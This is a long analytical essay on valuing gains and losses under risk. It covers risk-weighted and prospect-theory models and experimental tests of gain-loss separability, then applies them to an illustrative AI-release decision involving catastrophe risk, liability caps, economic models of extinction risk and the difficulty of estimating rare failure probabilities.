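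A defender could say that people may decide how much detail to consider, and so may treat $1 million as a final outcome. Thoma and Weisberg answer that value lies in detailed outcomes, and that people have reason to include more detail if it would change their choice.

The reply also weakens the case against C. Suppose the person's other affairs vary independently, in a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 100. Under p squared, the gap between A and C shrinks from 3.6 to about 0.7, because most of the spread in the final result now comes from those other affairs. Under the exponential utility function, the gap stays at 1.8. An assessor who applies risk weights to one project in isolation, when the organisation has many other uncertain projects, will therefore penalise its upside variance too heavily.

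*Rational risk-aversion* (2024) raises a different objection to risk-weighted utility, which is that someone indifferent between two options should also be indifferent between either one and a coin flip between them. Risk-weighted utility violates this. With p squared as the risk function, A and a certain 4.4 are equally good, but a coin flip between them is worth only about 3.2. The paper also considers expected utility too restrictive, and argues that no existing theory handles risk adequately.

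The reply from background uncertainty shows that Bob's attitude supports penalising spread in any single choice less strongly than the isolated example suggests, though it doesn't show that he is irrational.

### When returns compound

Spread among gains can also hurt someone who has neither Alice's reasons nor Bob's, if each result multiplies what they already have. Suppose the payoffs are percentages of current wealth and an investor stakes everything once a year. A and C both average 8% a year, but C usually returns 5% and occasionally 60%, which compounds more slowly than A's steadier returns. Averaging the logarithms of the yearly multiples gives a long-run growth rate of 7.5% for A, 6.6% for C and 13.1% for B. After 30 years, an investor with typical luck would have about 8.7 times their starting wealth with A and 6.8 times with C. With D, they would have a 96% chance of being left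 with nothing by then, because a single loss of 100% wipes them out.

This is no reason to subtract a penalty from a fund's published compound growth rate. That figure already reflects the growth lost to the spread, so a penalty would be another case of double counting.

The value of a risky investment depends largely on whether the investor has to reinvest everything. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a startup with a 20% chance of returning ten times the investment and an 80% chance of losing it all, so the money doubles on average. Someone who stakes their whole wealth on such a startup ten times in a row has a 99.99999% chance of going bankrupt. If they instead receive £100,000 each year and stake only that, they have an 89% chance of at least one success in ten years, and one success returns as much as leaving all the money in the bank.

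A and C still have the same average wealth after 30 years, about 10 times the starting amount, but C's average depends more on a few extraordinarily lucky runs. An investor who valued every extra dollar equally would be indifferent between them. Compounding is therefore a reason to prefer A only for someone who cares more about the typical result than about those rare fortunes, as most people saving for retirement do.

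### When people need to know what is coming

Sometimes an unexpectedly good result causes trouble. A clinic that plans for 10 patients and gets 60 may have to turn people away, and a budget office can't spend a surplus it learns about on the last day of the year. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* argues that a person can coherently want predictability for its own sake.

*Flexible risk design using bi-directional dispersion* (Holland, 2023) gives a formal version of this for machine learning. It proposes training systems with a score that penalises deviations from a threshold in both directions. The score applies to the system's error, so "upside" in the paper means unusually large errors, and deviations on the other side are unusually good results. With some settings, the score reduces to the mean error plus half its variance. Other settings make the penalty grow more slowly as deviations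 get larger, or stop growing.

Holland compared this score with several one-sided ones by simulating errors from a lopsided distribution and then reversing it, much like the mirrored pair. When the long tail moved from large errors to small ones, the one-sided scores fell sharply, but the two-sided score did not. This is deliberate, because the two-sided score is meant to control how strongly extreme results in either direction influence training, and unusual data can produce both. Holland does not claim that a smaller error is a worse outcome.

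For choices between gambles like A and B, subtracting any loss from surprise directly from the payoffs is safer than applying a general penalty on spread. If coping with a windfall reduces its value by 5, B's prize is worth 95, and B still dominates A. The loss would have to exceed 80 before the larger prize became a disadvantage. An assessor who has to write that figure down can judge whether it is believable, whereas a general penalty hides it.

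### When value is close to linear

Alice's argument assumes that the gains go to one person who eventually has enough, and it is much weaker when the gains are spread over many people. If the payoffs are lives saved, the sixtieth person rescued has as much to gain as the fifth. For a donor who counts them equally, utility is linear in lives saved, so diminishing value gives no reason to prefer A to C.

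In a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a contributor writing as simon applies this to charity and argues that donors should be close to neutral about risk. The argument holds for the good achieved but not necessarily for the money given, because a charity may fund its best projects first, so that each further million saves fewer lives. A donor has to allow for this before treating the payoffs as linear.

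Linear value has a less comfortable consequence too. It removes the penalty for spread among losses along with the penalty for spread among gains, so expected utility rates D as highly as A, although D has a 10% chance of costing 100 lives. Someone who rejects that conclusion needs another reason to weight the bad end more heavily. Bob's attitude would supply one, but it would also rank A above C. (Prospect theory, which describes gains and losses with separate curves, allows the two to come apart.)

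### When losses are capped

Variance can even be attractive when losses are capped. If insurance or limited liability prevents D's owner from losing more than 20, D pays −20, +10 or +100. These are B's payoffs, so the cap doubles D's mean from 8 to 16. Investors in new companies and holders of options often benefit in this way, since they can lose only what they paid.

The cap doesn't make spread among gains attractive. Neither A nor C ever loses more than 20, so the cap leaves both unchanged, and someone with concave utility still prefers A. simon recommends variance when the downside is small and bounded and the potential upside is very high. That advice is right for choosing between A and B, but a bounded downside alone isn't enough to decide between A and C.

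Capping the owner's losses may also shift them to someone else. If D's full loss of 100 still occurs, someone else bears the 80 beyond the cap. They lose 8 on average, and the owner's extra 8 comes entirely from them. A lender or an insurer may have agreed to this for a fee, but the people harmed by a company, including an AI developer whose own losses are capped, usually haven't. simon considers uncertain global health projects a better fit for the argument than AI safety research or political lobbying, because a failed health project is unlikely to do harm, while the other two could backfire.

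Spread among gains becomes valuable when a person can make several attempts and keep only the best result. The best of two plays averages 11.6 for A and 15.2 for C, and the best of ten averages about 16.5 for A and 40.8 for C. MacIver, in *Relaxing some assumptions from the "high variance strategies" post*, shows that the value of extra spread depends on the shape of the distribution. If each attempt ends exactly one standard deviation above or below the mean, raising the mean always improves the expected best result more than raising the standard deviation by the same amount. If each attempt has some fixed chance of landing more than one standard deviation above the mean, raising the standard deviation improves it more once there are enough attempts.

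A drug company screening compounds can work this way, because it discards the ones that fail in the laboratory. The same calculation gives an average of about 68.6 for the best of ten plays of D, which makes D look better than C. But the calculation is valid only if losses can be discarded too, and ten plays of D have a 65% chance of including at least one loss of 100.

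## Whether gains and losses can be valued independently

An assessor who reports gains and losses separately may be claiming any of three things:

- **Two numbers exist.** For any gamble and reference point, the assessor can calculate one figure for the gains and another for the losses.
- **Preferences are independent.** How someone ranks two sets of gains doesn't depend on the losses that come with them, or the other way round.
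- **Actions are independent.** A decision can change the gains without changing the losses, or the losses without changing the gains.

Gains and losses can be averaged separately whenever those averages are finite, because every outcome is above the reference point, below it or exactly on it. Separating them arithmetically doesn't make preferences or actions independent.

An action that reduces losses can also reduce gains. Suppose the owner of gamble D buys insurance that pays 80 if D loses 100, for a fair premium of 8. The payoffs become −28, +2 and +92. The average loss falls from 10 to 2.8, but the average gain also falls, from 18 to 10.8. In other cases the link is physical, as when a higher dose of a drug strengthens both its benefits and its side effects. The assessor should therefore calculate both sides for each available option, rather than assume that the losses can be removed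 without changing the gains.

Whether preferences are independent is harder to settle, and psychologists have tested it directly.

### Cumulative prospect theory

Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, is the revised version of prospect theory that respects dominance. Bastianello, Chateauneuf and Cornet (2023), in *Gain-Loss Hedging and Cumulative Prospect Theory*, write the value of a gamble in a simple form:

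value = gain part − λ × loss part

The multiplier λ measures loss aversion, and losses count for more than gains of the same size if it is above 1. Each part has its own function for turning probabilities into weights. Bastianello and colleagues treat the value of money as a straight line on each side, while the 1992 version raises each amount to the power 0.88, so that further gains and further losses both matter less and less. Its weighting function is:

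w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, and λ at 2.25. With these values of γ, w overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones. If there are several possible gains, the best one gets the weight w assigns to its probability, and each lower gain gets the increase in w when its probability is added to those of the better gains. Losses are weighted the same way, starting from the worst.

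Take a gamble with a 25% chance of winning 100, a 50% chance of losing 50 and otherwise nothing. The code file *Test Birnbaum Bahra 2007* applies the 1992 settings to it:

- The gain part is w(0.25) × 100^0.88 = 0.291 × 57.5 = 16.73.
- The loss part, including loss aversion, is 2.25 × w(0.5) × 50^0.88 = 2.25 × 0.454 × 31.3 = 31.94.
- The total is 16.73 − 31.94 = −15.21, about as bad as losing 8.77 for certain, although the gamble's average is 0.

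The same settings give these values for the four gambles, with small differences from rounding:

| Gamble | Gain part | Loss part, with loss aversion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.6 | −5.3 | 1.2 |
| B | 14.7 | −5.3 | 9.4 |
| C | 9.0 | −5.3 | 3.7 |
| D | 14.7 | −22.0 | −7.3 |

C ranks above A here, even though the value of gains is concave, because the 10% chance of the top prize gets a weight of 0.19. The theory can therefore describe someone who likes spread among gains but rejects D. Neither concave utility nor Buchak's risk weighting with p squared allows that combination. But the weighting doesn't justify choosing C, because someone who knows that the chance is 10% has no obvious reason to treat it as 19%.

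The result for D depends heavily on λ. *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* estimated λ at between 1.25 and 1.45, well below 2.25. With those values and the other settings unchanged, D's total would be between 0.5 and 2.5, so the person would accept it. *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence* (Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues, 2026) measured people's attitudes to gains and losses in experiments on work and exchange. It found wide variation between people and evidence against the assumption that everyone is loss-averse. An assessor who needs a client's λ would do better to measure it than to assume it is 2.25.

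### Wu and Markle's test

For any value of λ, the theory implies gain-loss separability, meaning that the value of a mixed gamble is the value of its gains plus the value of its losses. Someone who prefers both the gains and the losses of one gamble to those of another must therefore prefer the whole gamble. George Wu and Alex Markle tested a closely related condition, double matching, which requires two gambles to be equally good overall if their gains are equally good and their losses are equally good.

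In *An Empirical Test of Gain-Loss Separability in Prospect Theory* (Wu and Markle 2008), they asked people to choose between two sets of gains, between two sets of losses, and between the mixed gambles made by combining them. Kontek (2011), in *What is the Actual Shape of Perception Utility?*, reproduces one set of choices:

| Choice | H | L | Chose H | Chose L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains only | 40% chance of winning $750 | 60% chance of winning $500 | 26.4% | 73.6% |
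| Losses only | 60% chance of losing $1,000 | 40% chance of losing $1,500 | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| Mixed | Both of the above | Both of the above | 51.4% | 48.6% |

About three quarters of people preferred L's gains to H's, and about three quarters preferred L's losses to H's. But when people saw the gains and losses together, slightly more than half chose H.

These percentages alone don't prove that any individual was inconsistent. Suppose the same people answered all three questions, and nobody who chose H for gains also chose it for losses. The two groups would add up to 51.4%, exactly the share who chose H in the mixed version, so everyone who chose it there could have preferred either its gains or its losses. That explanation is less believable if the pattern recurs. HKUST's *When gamblers make wrong call* (2010), a summary from Markle's university in Hong Kong, reports that it appeared in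 28 of 34 tests.

In the summary's second example, H offered an even chance of gaining $4,200 or losing $3,000, and L offered a 75% chance of gaining $3,000 and a 25% chance of losing $4,500. L averages $1,125 and H averages $600. People chose L by a wide margin when they saw gains and losses separately, but 52% chose H when they saw the mixed gambles.

Wu and Markle attribute this to people paying less attention to probabilities in mixed gambles. In both examples, H's best and worst outcomes are each better than the other gamble's, so a person who ignored the probabilities would always choose H. They suggest that the possibility of a loss may put people in an emotional frame of mind that also affects how they treat gains, or that gains and losses may be too different to compare easily.

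Kontek objects that such a change in sensitivity to probability would be a previously unreported effect. He proposes that people value all outcomes on one logarithmic curve when a gain is possible, and use a different curve for losses when no gain is possible. A loss of $1,500 then looks much worse than a loss of $1,000 in the mixed choice, but not in the choice between losses. His proposal fits the example, but it also gives up independence, because the value of a loss depends on whether the person could also have won something.

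### Birnbaum and Bahra's test

Birnbaum and Bahra (2007), in *Gain-Loss Separability and Coalescing in Risky Decision Making*, compared prospect theory with a rival, the transfer of attention exchange (TAX) model. The two theories differ on why people are loss averse, for example why many would rather have $1 for certain than an even chance of winning $100 or losing $80. *A Comparison of Two Theories of Loss Aversion in Risky Decision Making* explains that in prospect theory, losing $80 hurts more than winning $100 pleases, while in TAX, people give more attention to the worse outcome. With typical settings, the worse of two equally likely outcomes gets two thirds of the weight, so TAX values the gamble at (100 − 2 × 80) / 3 = −20.

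With four equally likely outcomes, the same settings give weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 from best to worst. An outcome's weight therefore depends on its rank among all the outcomes, gains and losses together. Birnbaum and Bahra used pairs such as this one, in which each payoff has a probability of 25%:

- F pays 100, 0, −50 or −50.
- G pays 50, 50, 0 or −100.

Under the TAX model, G's gains are worth 20.7 and F's are worth 13.8. G's losses are worth −13.8 and F's are worth −20.7, so G is better on both sides. As whole gambles, F is worth 10 + 0 − 15 − 20 = −25 and G is worth 5 + 10 + 0 − 40 = −25. The model therefore predicts that people who prefer both G's gains and G's losses will be indifferent between F and G.

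The experiment also tested coalescing, the principle that two 25% chances of losing 50 are the same as one 50% chance of losing 50. Cumulative prospect theory also implies this principle. In TAX, merging the two chances leaves fewer outcomes to share the weight, and F's value rises to −15.5 while G's falls to −34.5.

Birnbaum and Bahra found systematic violations of both gain-loss separability and coalescing. To address the doubt about group percentages, they also analysed each person's pattern of choices, allowing a different error rate for each choice. The TAX model, using settings from earlier data, predicted the majority choices fairly well, including when people would be indifferent. Wu and Markle had proposed a version of prospect theory that permits violations of separability, but it still implies coalescing, so the violations of coalescing contradict it too.

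The violations of coalescing make the violations of separability harder to interpret. If merging two identical outcomes can change a choice, some of the apparent interaction between gains and losses may come from how the experimenter wrote out the gamble. Birnbaum (2006) had already described systematic violations of both coalescing and first-order dominance, so a common pattern of choice isn't necessarily one that an assessor should copy.

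*Revisiting the Gain–Loss Separability Assumption in Prospect Theory* (2012) tested separability with randomly generated gambles, both by having people choose between two gambles and by eliciting their certainty equivalents for each one. Separability failed under both methods, but more often when people chose between gambles. The two methods also produced different kinds of violation, so a person's answers depend partly on how the experimenter asks.

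An assessor who asks a client about gains and losses separately, then adds the answers, may therefore recommend an option the client would refuse if shown the whole. The client's reaction to the whole isn't always the better guide. In the HKUST example, people chose the gamble with the much higher average only when they saw the two sides separately, perhaps because the probabilities were easier to understand that way. It makes sense to show the client both the parts and the whole, and to ask about any conflict between the client's answers.

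### What adds up and what doesn't

Expected utility also implies gain-loss separability, so these experiments count against it too as a description of behaviour, at least if each person has one fixed utility function. As a method of valuing options, it allows a simple sum. For a fixed reference point t:

expected utility − u(t) = sum over gains of p × [u(x) − u(t)] + sum over losses of p × [u(x) − u(t)]

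With the utility function 1 − exp(−x/50) and a reference point of 0, A's gains contribute 0.178 and its losses −0.049, for a total of 0.129. C's gains contribute 0.146 and its losses also −0.049. A's advantage of 0.032 would be the same if the possible loss in both gambles were 100. Utilities can be added this way, but certainty equivalents cannot. The certainty equivalent of A's gains alone is 9.8 and that of its losses alone is −2.4, which add up to 7.4, but the certainty equivalent of A as a whole is 6.9.

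Expected utility's independence axiom makes the sum possible. As stated in *Black-Box Strategies and Equilibrium for Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Players* (2020), the axiom requires that someone who likes one lottery at least as much as another still does so after each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third lottery.

Ratios can break this rule. Omega, the average gain divided by the average loss, is 5 for A and 10 for a smaller option with an average gain of 1 and an average loss of 0.1, so the smaller option ranks first. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the person gets the option they chose or a 10% chance of losing 20. The smaller option's average gain becomes 0.5 and its average loss 1.05, while A's become 5 and 2. Omega is now 0.48 for the smaller option and 2.5 for A, so the order reverses even though the coin flip added the same possibility to both.

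Tail averages don't combine this way either. Suppose a gamble has a 20% chance of losing 100 and otherwise changes nothing. Its expected shortfall in the worst 10% of cases is 100. If a coin flip decides whether the gamble happens, the chance of loss halves to 10%, but the expected shortfall is still 100. The average loss does fall as it should, from 20 to 10.

Even when the gains and losses of one project can be valued separately and added, the values of two projects may not add up. Bastianello and colleagues give an example with two possible states. One asset pays 20 in the first state and nothing in the second, and another pays 10 in both. Suppose the states are equally likely, the owner uses the true probabilities and losses count double. Both assets are then worth 10. If the owner also has to pay 10 in the second state, the first asset leaves them with 20 or −10, which is worth 10 −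 10 = 0. The second leaves them with 10 or 0, which is worth 5, because its income in the second state covers the payment.

Bastianello and colleagues call this gain-loss hedging. Cumulative prospect theory allows it because the theory adds up everything a person receives and pays in each state before separating gains from losses. That order is reasonable when the same person receives the income and makes the payment.

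### When one group gains and another loses

Suppose in one state of the world a project gives 100 to one group and takes 60 from another. If the assessor combines the two groups' results first, she records a gain of 40 and no loss. If she keeps a separate account for each group, she records a gain of 100 and a loss of 60.

The choice between these accounts can reverse the decision. If losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, the project scores 40 on the net account and 100 − 135 = −35 on the separate accounts. With a multiplier of 1.45, the separate accounts give +13. The right multiplier here depends on how much one group's loss should count against another group's gain, a moral question that experiments on loss aversion can't settle because they measure how people feel about their own gains and losses.

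Adding the groups' outcomes together can also hide uncertainty. Suppose a coin flip decides which group gains 100 and which loses 60. The total is 40 either way, so its variance is zero, but each group has an even chance of losing 60.

Netting is easiest to defend when the gains and losses reach the same people. It is also defensible when the winners compensate the losers. If the winners hand over 60 of their 100, they keep 40 and nobody loses, so counting gains and losses separately gives the same verdict as netting them. Netting can also be defended when everyone accepts a fair gamble beforehand. In the coin-flip version, each group gains 20 on average, and both might agree to it, though one will still end up worse off.

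The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks argued in 1939 for a weaker condition, that the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers, even if they don't. The project passes, since 100 is more than 60. One argument for this condition is that compensation is expensive to organise, and requiring it every time would block many useful projects, such as a new road that takes some trade from shops on the old one. Another is that if a government makes many such decisions and different people lose each time, most people may gain overall. But the group that lost 60 is still worse off if nobody compensates it, and the second argument fails if the same people keep losing.

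Irreversible harm further weakens the case for netting gains against losses. Someone who loses income this year can be compensated or benefit from a later project, but someone who dies cannot. People also have time to stop a reversible project if its losses are larger than forecast.

Another objection is that a larger benefit may not justify a loss that violates someone's rights. If the loss of 60 is the harm from testing a drug on people who never agreed to take part, raising the benefit to others from 100 to 200 doesn't make the trial acceptable. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that adding up satisfactions across a society treats many people as if they were one. A person may choose to suffer now for a greater benefit later, but that doesn't entitle them to impose the suffering on someone else.

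A loss that is recorded separately need not block a project. It may be right to go ahead with a vaccination programme that saves thousands of people and seriously injures a few. A separate record of the injuries shows the government whom it needs to compensate, which a net figure for lives saved would not.

Separate accounts for two groups can still hide losses inside each group. A group that loses 60 overall might include one person who loses 100 and another who gains 40. Ideally the assessor would keep an account for each person, but they rarely have the data to do so. In practice, they can group people who are likely to gain or lose together, and state which gains and losses each total combines.

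## Working through a release in which benefit and catastrophe rise together

An AI developer deciding whether to release a new system may face a choice like the one between gambles A and D, because the skills that make a system more useful can also make it more dangerous. A system that is better at designing medicines may also be better at designing poisons. A small model with invented numbers can show which part of such a gamble should count against release.

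### A model of the decision

If the developer releases the system, the result is a catastrophe with probability p, counted as a loss of 10,000, and otherwise a benefit b. Both amounts are totals for everyone affected, measured relative to withholding the system, so withholding scores 0. At the highest capability level, the developer can also restrict access, which reduces both the benefit and the danger.

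| Option | b | p | Average gain | Average loss | Expected value | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low capability | 10 | 0.01% | 10.0 | 1 | 9.0 | 0.10% |
| Middle capability | 20 | 0.1% | 20.0 | 10 | 10.0 | 0.20% |
| Top capability, full release | 40 | 1% | 39.6 | 100 | −60.4 | 0.40% |
| Top capability, restricted | 25 | 0.1% | 25.0 | 10 | 15.0 | 0.25% |

The expected value is (1 − p) × b − p × 10,000. Setting it to zero and solving for p gives the break-even probability:

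break-even p = b / (b + 10,000)

On average, release is better than withholding only if p is below this break-even probability. Each step up in capability doubles the benefit, which almost doubles the break-even probability, but it also multiplies p by ten. As a result, p rises from a tenth of the break-even probability at low capability to two and a half times it at top capability.

Value at risk, a common risk measure, doesn't reflect catastrophes with a probability below 5% when it is set at the 5% level. Full release would therefore rank as the safest of the four options, with a gain of 40 at the edge of the worst 5% of cases. Expected shortfall in the worst 1% of cases does reflect these catastrophes, at 90 for the low-capability release, about 980 for the middle and restricted releases, and 10,000 for full release.

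### Separating the gain from the danger

Full release at top capability has a higher b and a higher p than the middle release, but only the higher p makes it worse. Raising b from 20 to 40 with p still at 0.1% increases the expected value from 10 to 30, while raising p to 1% with b still at 20 lowers it from 10 to −80.2. The larger benefit is worth having, and the developer should reject full release only because it also makes catastrophe ten times as likely.

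Restricted access partly breaks that link. It lowers the benefit by 15 but cuts the average loss from 100 to 10. It also first-order dominates the middle release, since it has the same chance of catastrophe and a larger benefit when no catastrophe occurs.

Suppose the restricted release also has a 0.1% chance of leading to a discovery worth 10,000 instead of the usual 25, while the chance of catastrophe stays the same. Like the move from A to B, this change improves the top of the distribution. The expected value rises from 15 to about 25, and the average loss is still 10. But the variance doubles, from about 100,000 to 200,000. An assessor who subtracts 0.00014 times the variance from the mean would score the original release at 0.9 and the improved one at −3.1, approving the first and blocking the second.

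### What the developer stands to lose

These figures count everyone's losses, but a company can't lose more than it owns. If the developer receives the whole benefit and its loss is capped at 100, full release is worth 39.6 − 1 = 38.6 to the developer and restricted access is worth 24.9. The developer therefore prefers full release, which is the worst option for society. Full release breaks even for the developer when the probability of catastrophe is 40/140, or about 29%, compared with 0.4% for society.

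The developer would still prefer full release if it received only a quarter of the benefit, since full release would then be worth 8.9 to it and restricted access 6.1. A larger stake in the catastrophe could change the ranking. If the developer received the whole benefit, it would have to lose more than 1,625 in a catastrophe before it preferred restricted access to full release, and more than 3,960 before it preferred withholding to full release.

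Ordinary liability can't impose losses of that size on a company that goes bankrupt at 100. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that once the damages for a harm such as a million deaths would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets. The article suggests punitive damages as a remedy. Heavier liability has drawbacks too. Gans (2024) cites research by Galasso and Luo in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

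A charge paid before release avoids the bankruptcy problem. Full release exposes other people to an average loss of 0.01 × 9,900 = 99, and restricted access exposes them to 9.9. Charging the developer those amounts reduces its payoff from 38.6 to −60.4 for full release and from 24.9 to 15.0 for restricted access, so its payoffs equal the social values. The regulator would need a good estimate of p to set the charge.

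Competition can weaken the deterrent further. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to deploy artificial general intelligence in which a larger catastrophe doesn't deter the competitors. A developer that waits may lose out to a successful rival or suffer the catastrophe that the rival causes. But waiting still reduces the risk to society unless the rival's release would cause the same catastrophe anyway. If the two releases carry independent 1% risks, the second adds almost one percentage point.

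### How large a benefit can offset a catastrophe

Even full release passes the test if its potential benefit is large enough. A 1% chance of gaining 10,000 would cancel the 1% chance of losing 10,000, leaving an expected value of about 39. The same netting made D look as good as A. Whether an enormous benefit should count in full depends on how quickly its value diminishes.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, studied this question for a risk of human extinction. He assumes that the futures in which AI greatly raises living standards are also the ones in which it is most likely to be lethal. In his first model, society decides how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year consumption grows by g, and there is a probability δ that everyone dies. Running it for longer is worthwhile as long as:

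δ × v < g

Here v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and annual consumption per person is about $40,000, so v is about 6. The rule has the same form as the break-even calculation, with the chance of a loss multiplied by its size on one side and a gain on the other.

Jones sets g at 10%. If δ is 2%, the expected loss is 12%, which exceeds g, so society should never start. If δ is 1%, the expected loss is 6%, so society should run the AI until people are rich enough for v to reach 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how sharply the utility curve bends. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), v rises slowly, and society runs the AI for 40 years. Consumption grows 55-fold, with a one in three chance of extinction along the way. With γ = 2, society stops after 4.5 years, when consumption is 57%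 higher and the total risk taken is 4%.

His second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when society adopts the AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking. "Singularity" means that consumption immediately becomes infinite. The columns for longer lives assume that AI also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year.

| γ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, longer lives | Singularity, longer lives |
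|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

A larger prize never lowers the cutoff, but even infinite consumption adds little to it in the lower rows, because utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ = 2 and today's consumption set at 1, utility is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Moving from a constant utility of 6 to a constant 7 is worth a risk of at most one in seven, or 14%. The cutoff is half that because the economy would have grown by 2% a year without AI.

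Longer lives have a much larger effect because extra years of life don't run into the same ceiling. The model discounts the future by 1% a year for time and another 1% for the chance of dying. Halving the death rate lowers the total from 2% to 1.5%, which makes a constant stream of utility worth a third more. A gain of a third justifies a risk of up to 25%, which accounts for most of the cutoffs in the last two columns.

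Jones describes his values for δ as "completely made up" and offers the models as a way to see which assumptions matter. Some of those assumptions favour taking the risk. The death rate stays at 1% forever without AI, so all future progress in medicine counts as a benefit of AI. The planner is also indifferent between losing 10% of the population for certain and a 10% chance of extinction, and Jones notes that many people would consider extinction worse. Giving more weight to the future doesn't reliably reduce the risk the planner will accept. With a discount rate close to zero and γ = 2, the cutoff for a singularity falls to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same but rises to 91% if they get longer.

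Later work has mostly confirmed the importance of curvature. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, finds very little tolerance of extinction risk when risk aversion is above 1, however much AI speeds up growth. When risk aversion is 1 or below, the tolerance is much higher and depends more on growth. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that such models assume a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. An assessor can allow for this by setting p to the chance of misalignment times the chance that misalignment leads to catastrophe.

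The models in *The A.I. Dilemma* also leave out spending on safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI as given and asks how much to spend on making it safer. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per capita.

His main case has a 1% extinction risk over ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations that varied the assumptions and placed no value on future generations, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the simulations, it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was very small or spending did little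 to reduce it. The same reasoning supports restricted access in the release model, because restricting access gives up 15 in benefits and reduces the average loss by 90.

### When damage grows with productivity

Caution can be warranted even without diminishing value. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society values every unit of output equally and still find that a more productive technology can call for slower adoption.

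In their model, each sector of the economy decides when to switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a disaster. The damage is proportional to the technology's productivity, and a sector that has already switched may be unable to switch back. Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever come. A sector should adopt once the extra output from doing so exceeds the expected cost of getting stuck, which is the product of three things:

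- the chance that the disaster arrives at that moment
- the chance that the sector can't switch back
- the present value of everything it would lose by being unable to

In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume an initial 20% chance that a disaster is coming, with an average wait of 20 years. If it came, half of the sectors using the new technology would be stuck with it and suffer damage of one to five times their output. The old technology grows by 2% a year, and the discount rate is 4%. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows by 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60. Their formula implies that after 40 years without a disaster, about 78% of sectors should have adopted the new technology if it grows by 2.6%, but only 30% if it grows by 3.8%.

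This happens because the damage grows along with the technology. At a 4% discount rate, a permanent stream of damage growing by 2.6% a year has a present value of about 71 times its current yearly amount. At 3.8% growth, the multiple is 500. The benefits of the faster technology are also enormous, but most of them lie in the distant future, so a delay of a few years loses little of them.

The example exaggerates the effect somewhat, because a growth rate of 3.8% is only just below the discount rate. The effect also takes time to appear. After 20 years, slightly more sectors use the faster-growing technology under the formula, about 5% compared with 3%. If the damage in a sector is smaller than the output it gets from the new technology, faster growth speeds up adoption.

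Damage that grows in proportion to the benefit wouldn't by itself reverse a single yes-or-no decision. If p stayed at 0.1% in the release model and the catastrophe's damage were always 500 times the benefit, release would be worth about half of b at every capability level, so more capability would always be better. Full release becomes the worse choice in that model because p rises with capability. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the caution comes from the chance of getting stuck and the opportunity to learn by waiting.

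The paper's model also assumes that firms bear only part of the damage they cause, so they adopt the technology too early. A tax equal to the expected damage each firm leaves to others, like the charge of 99 for full release, would correct this. But a single tax rate for all sectors may not be enough, because the sectors that harm society most aren't always the ones that bear the most harm themselves. The paper's example is a social media platform that profits from disinformation. When a single rate isn't enough, keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has a longer record can help.

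Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology, and they acknowledge that much depends on this assumption. If people discover the harmful uses only by using the technology, they learn less by waiting, and trying it in a few sectors may be better.

### Estimating a probability nobody has observed

All of these results depend on an assumed probability. Jones's spending model starts at 1%. Acemoglu and Lensman start at 20%, which they got by taking AI experts' median survey estimate of existential risk, about 10%, and doubling it to include lesser disasters.

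Testing can't easily give a better figure. As a rule of thumb, n independent trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the chance of failure is below 3/n. Showing that p is under 0.4% would therefore take about 750 trial releases without a catastrophe. Testers test individual tasks instead, but a release may involve a billion of them. To keep the total risk under 0.4%, the chance of catastrophe on each task has to be below about 4 in a trillion, and confirming that directly would take about 750 billion tests.

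Testers can instead extrapolate from near misses. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines a method that scores each test by how close the system came to failing, then uses the ten highest scores to predict the worst result in a much larger number of tasks. For example, if one test in 100 scores above 2 and one in 1,000 above 3, the method predicts that one in 10,000 will score above 4.

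They show that this method usually overestimates the danger, which is the safer mistake. It can underestimate the danger when the tests miss a rare kind of failure. If one prompt in 10,000 triggers such a failure, a set of 1,000 tests has a 90% chance of containing none, while a million uses would include about 100. Schwarzer and Niekum reduced the error by training systems to fail more predictably, though a predictable failure rate can still be high. They showed this only in two small experiments, one on keeping a password secret and one on moving through a grid.

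Extrapolating from less capable systems has a similar weakness. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes a system that causes no loss until some property, such as the computing power used to train it, crosses a threshold, after which the loss can be extreme. If AI systems behave like this, a good record at low and middle capability is weak evidence about p at the highest capability. The paper offers no data, and its mathematics is inconsistent because it assumes that larger losses occur closer to the threshold, then derives a formula in which they occur further from it.

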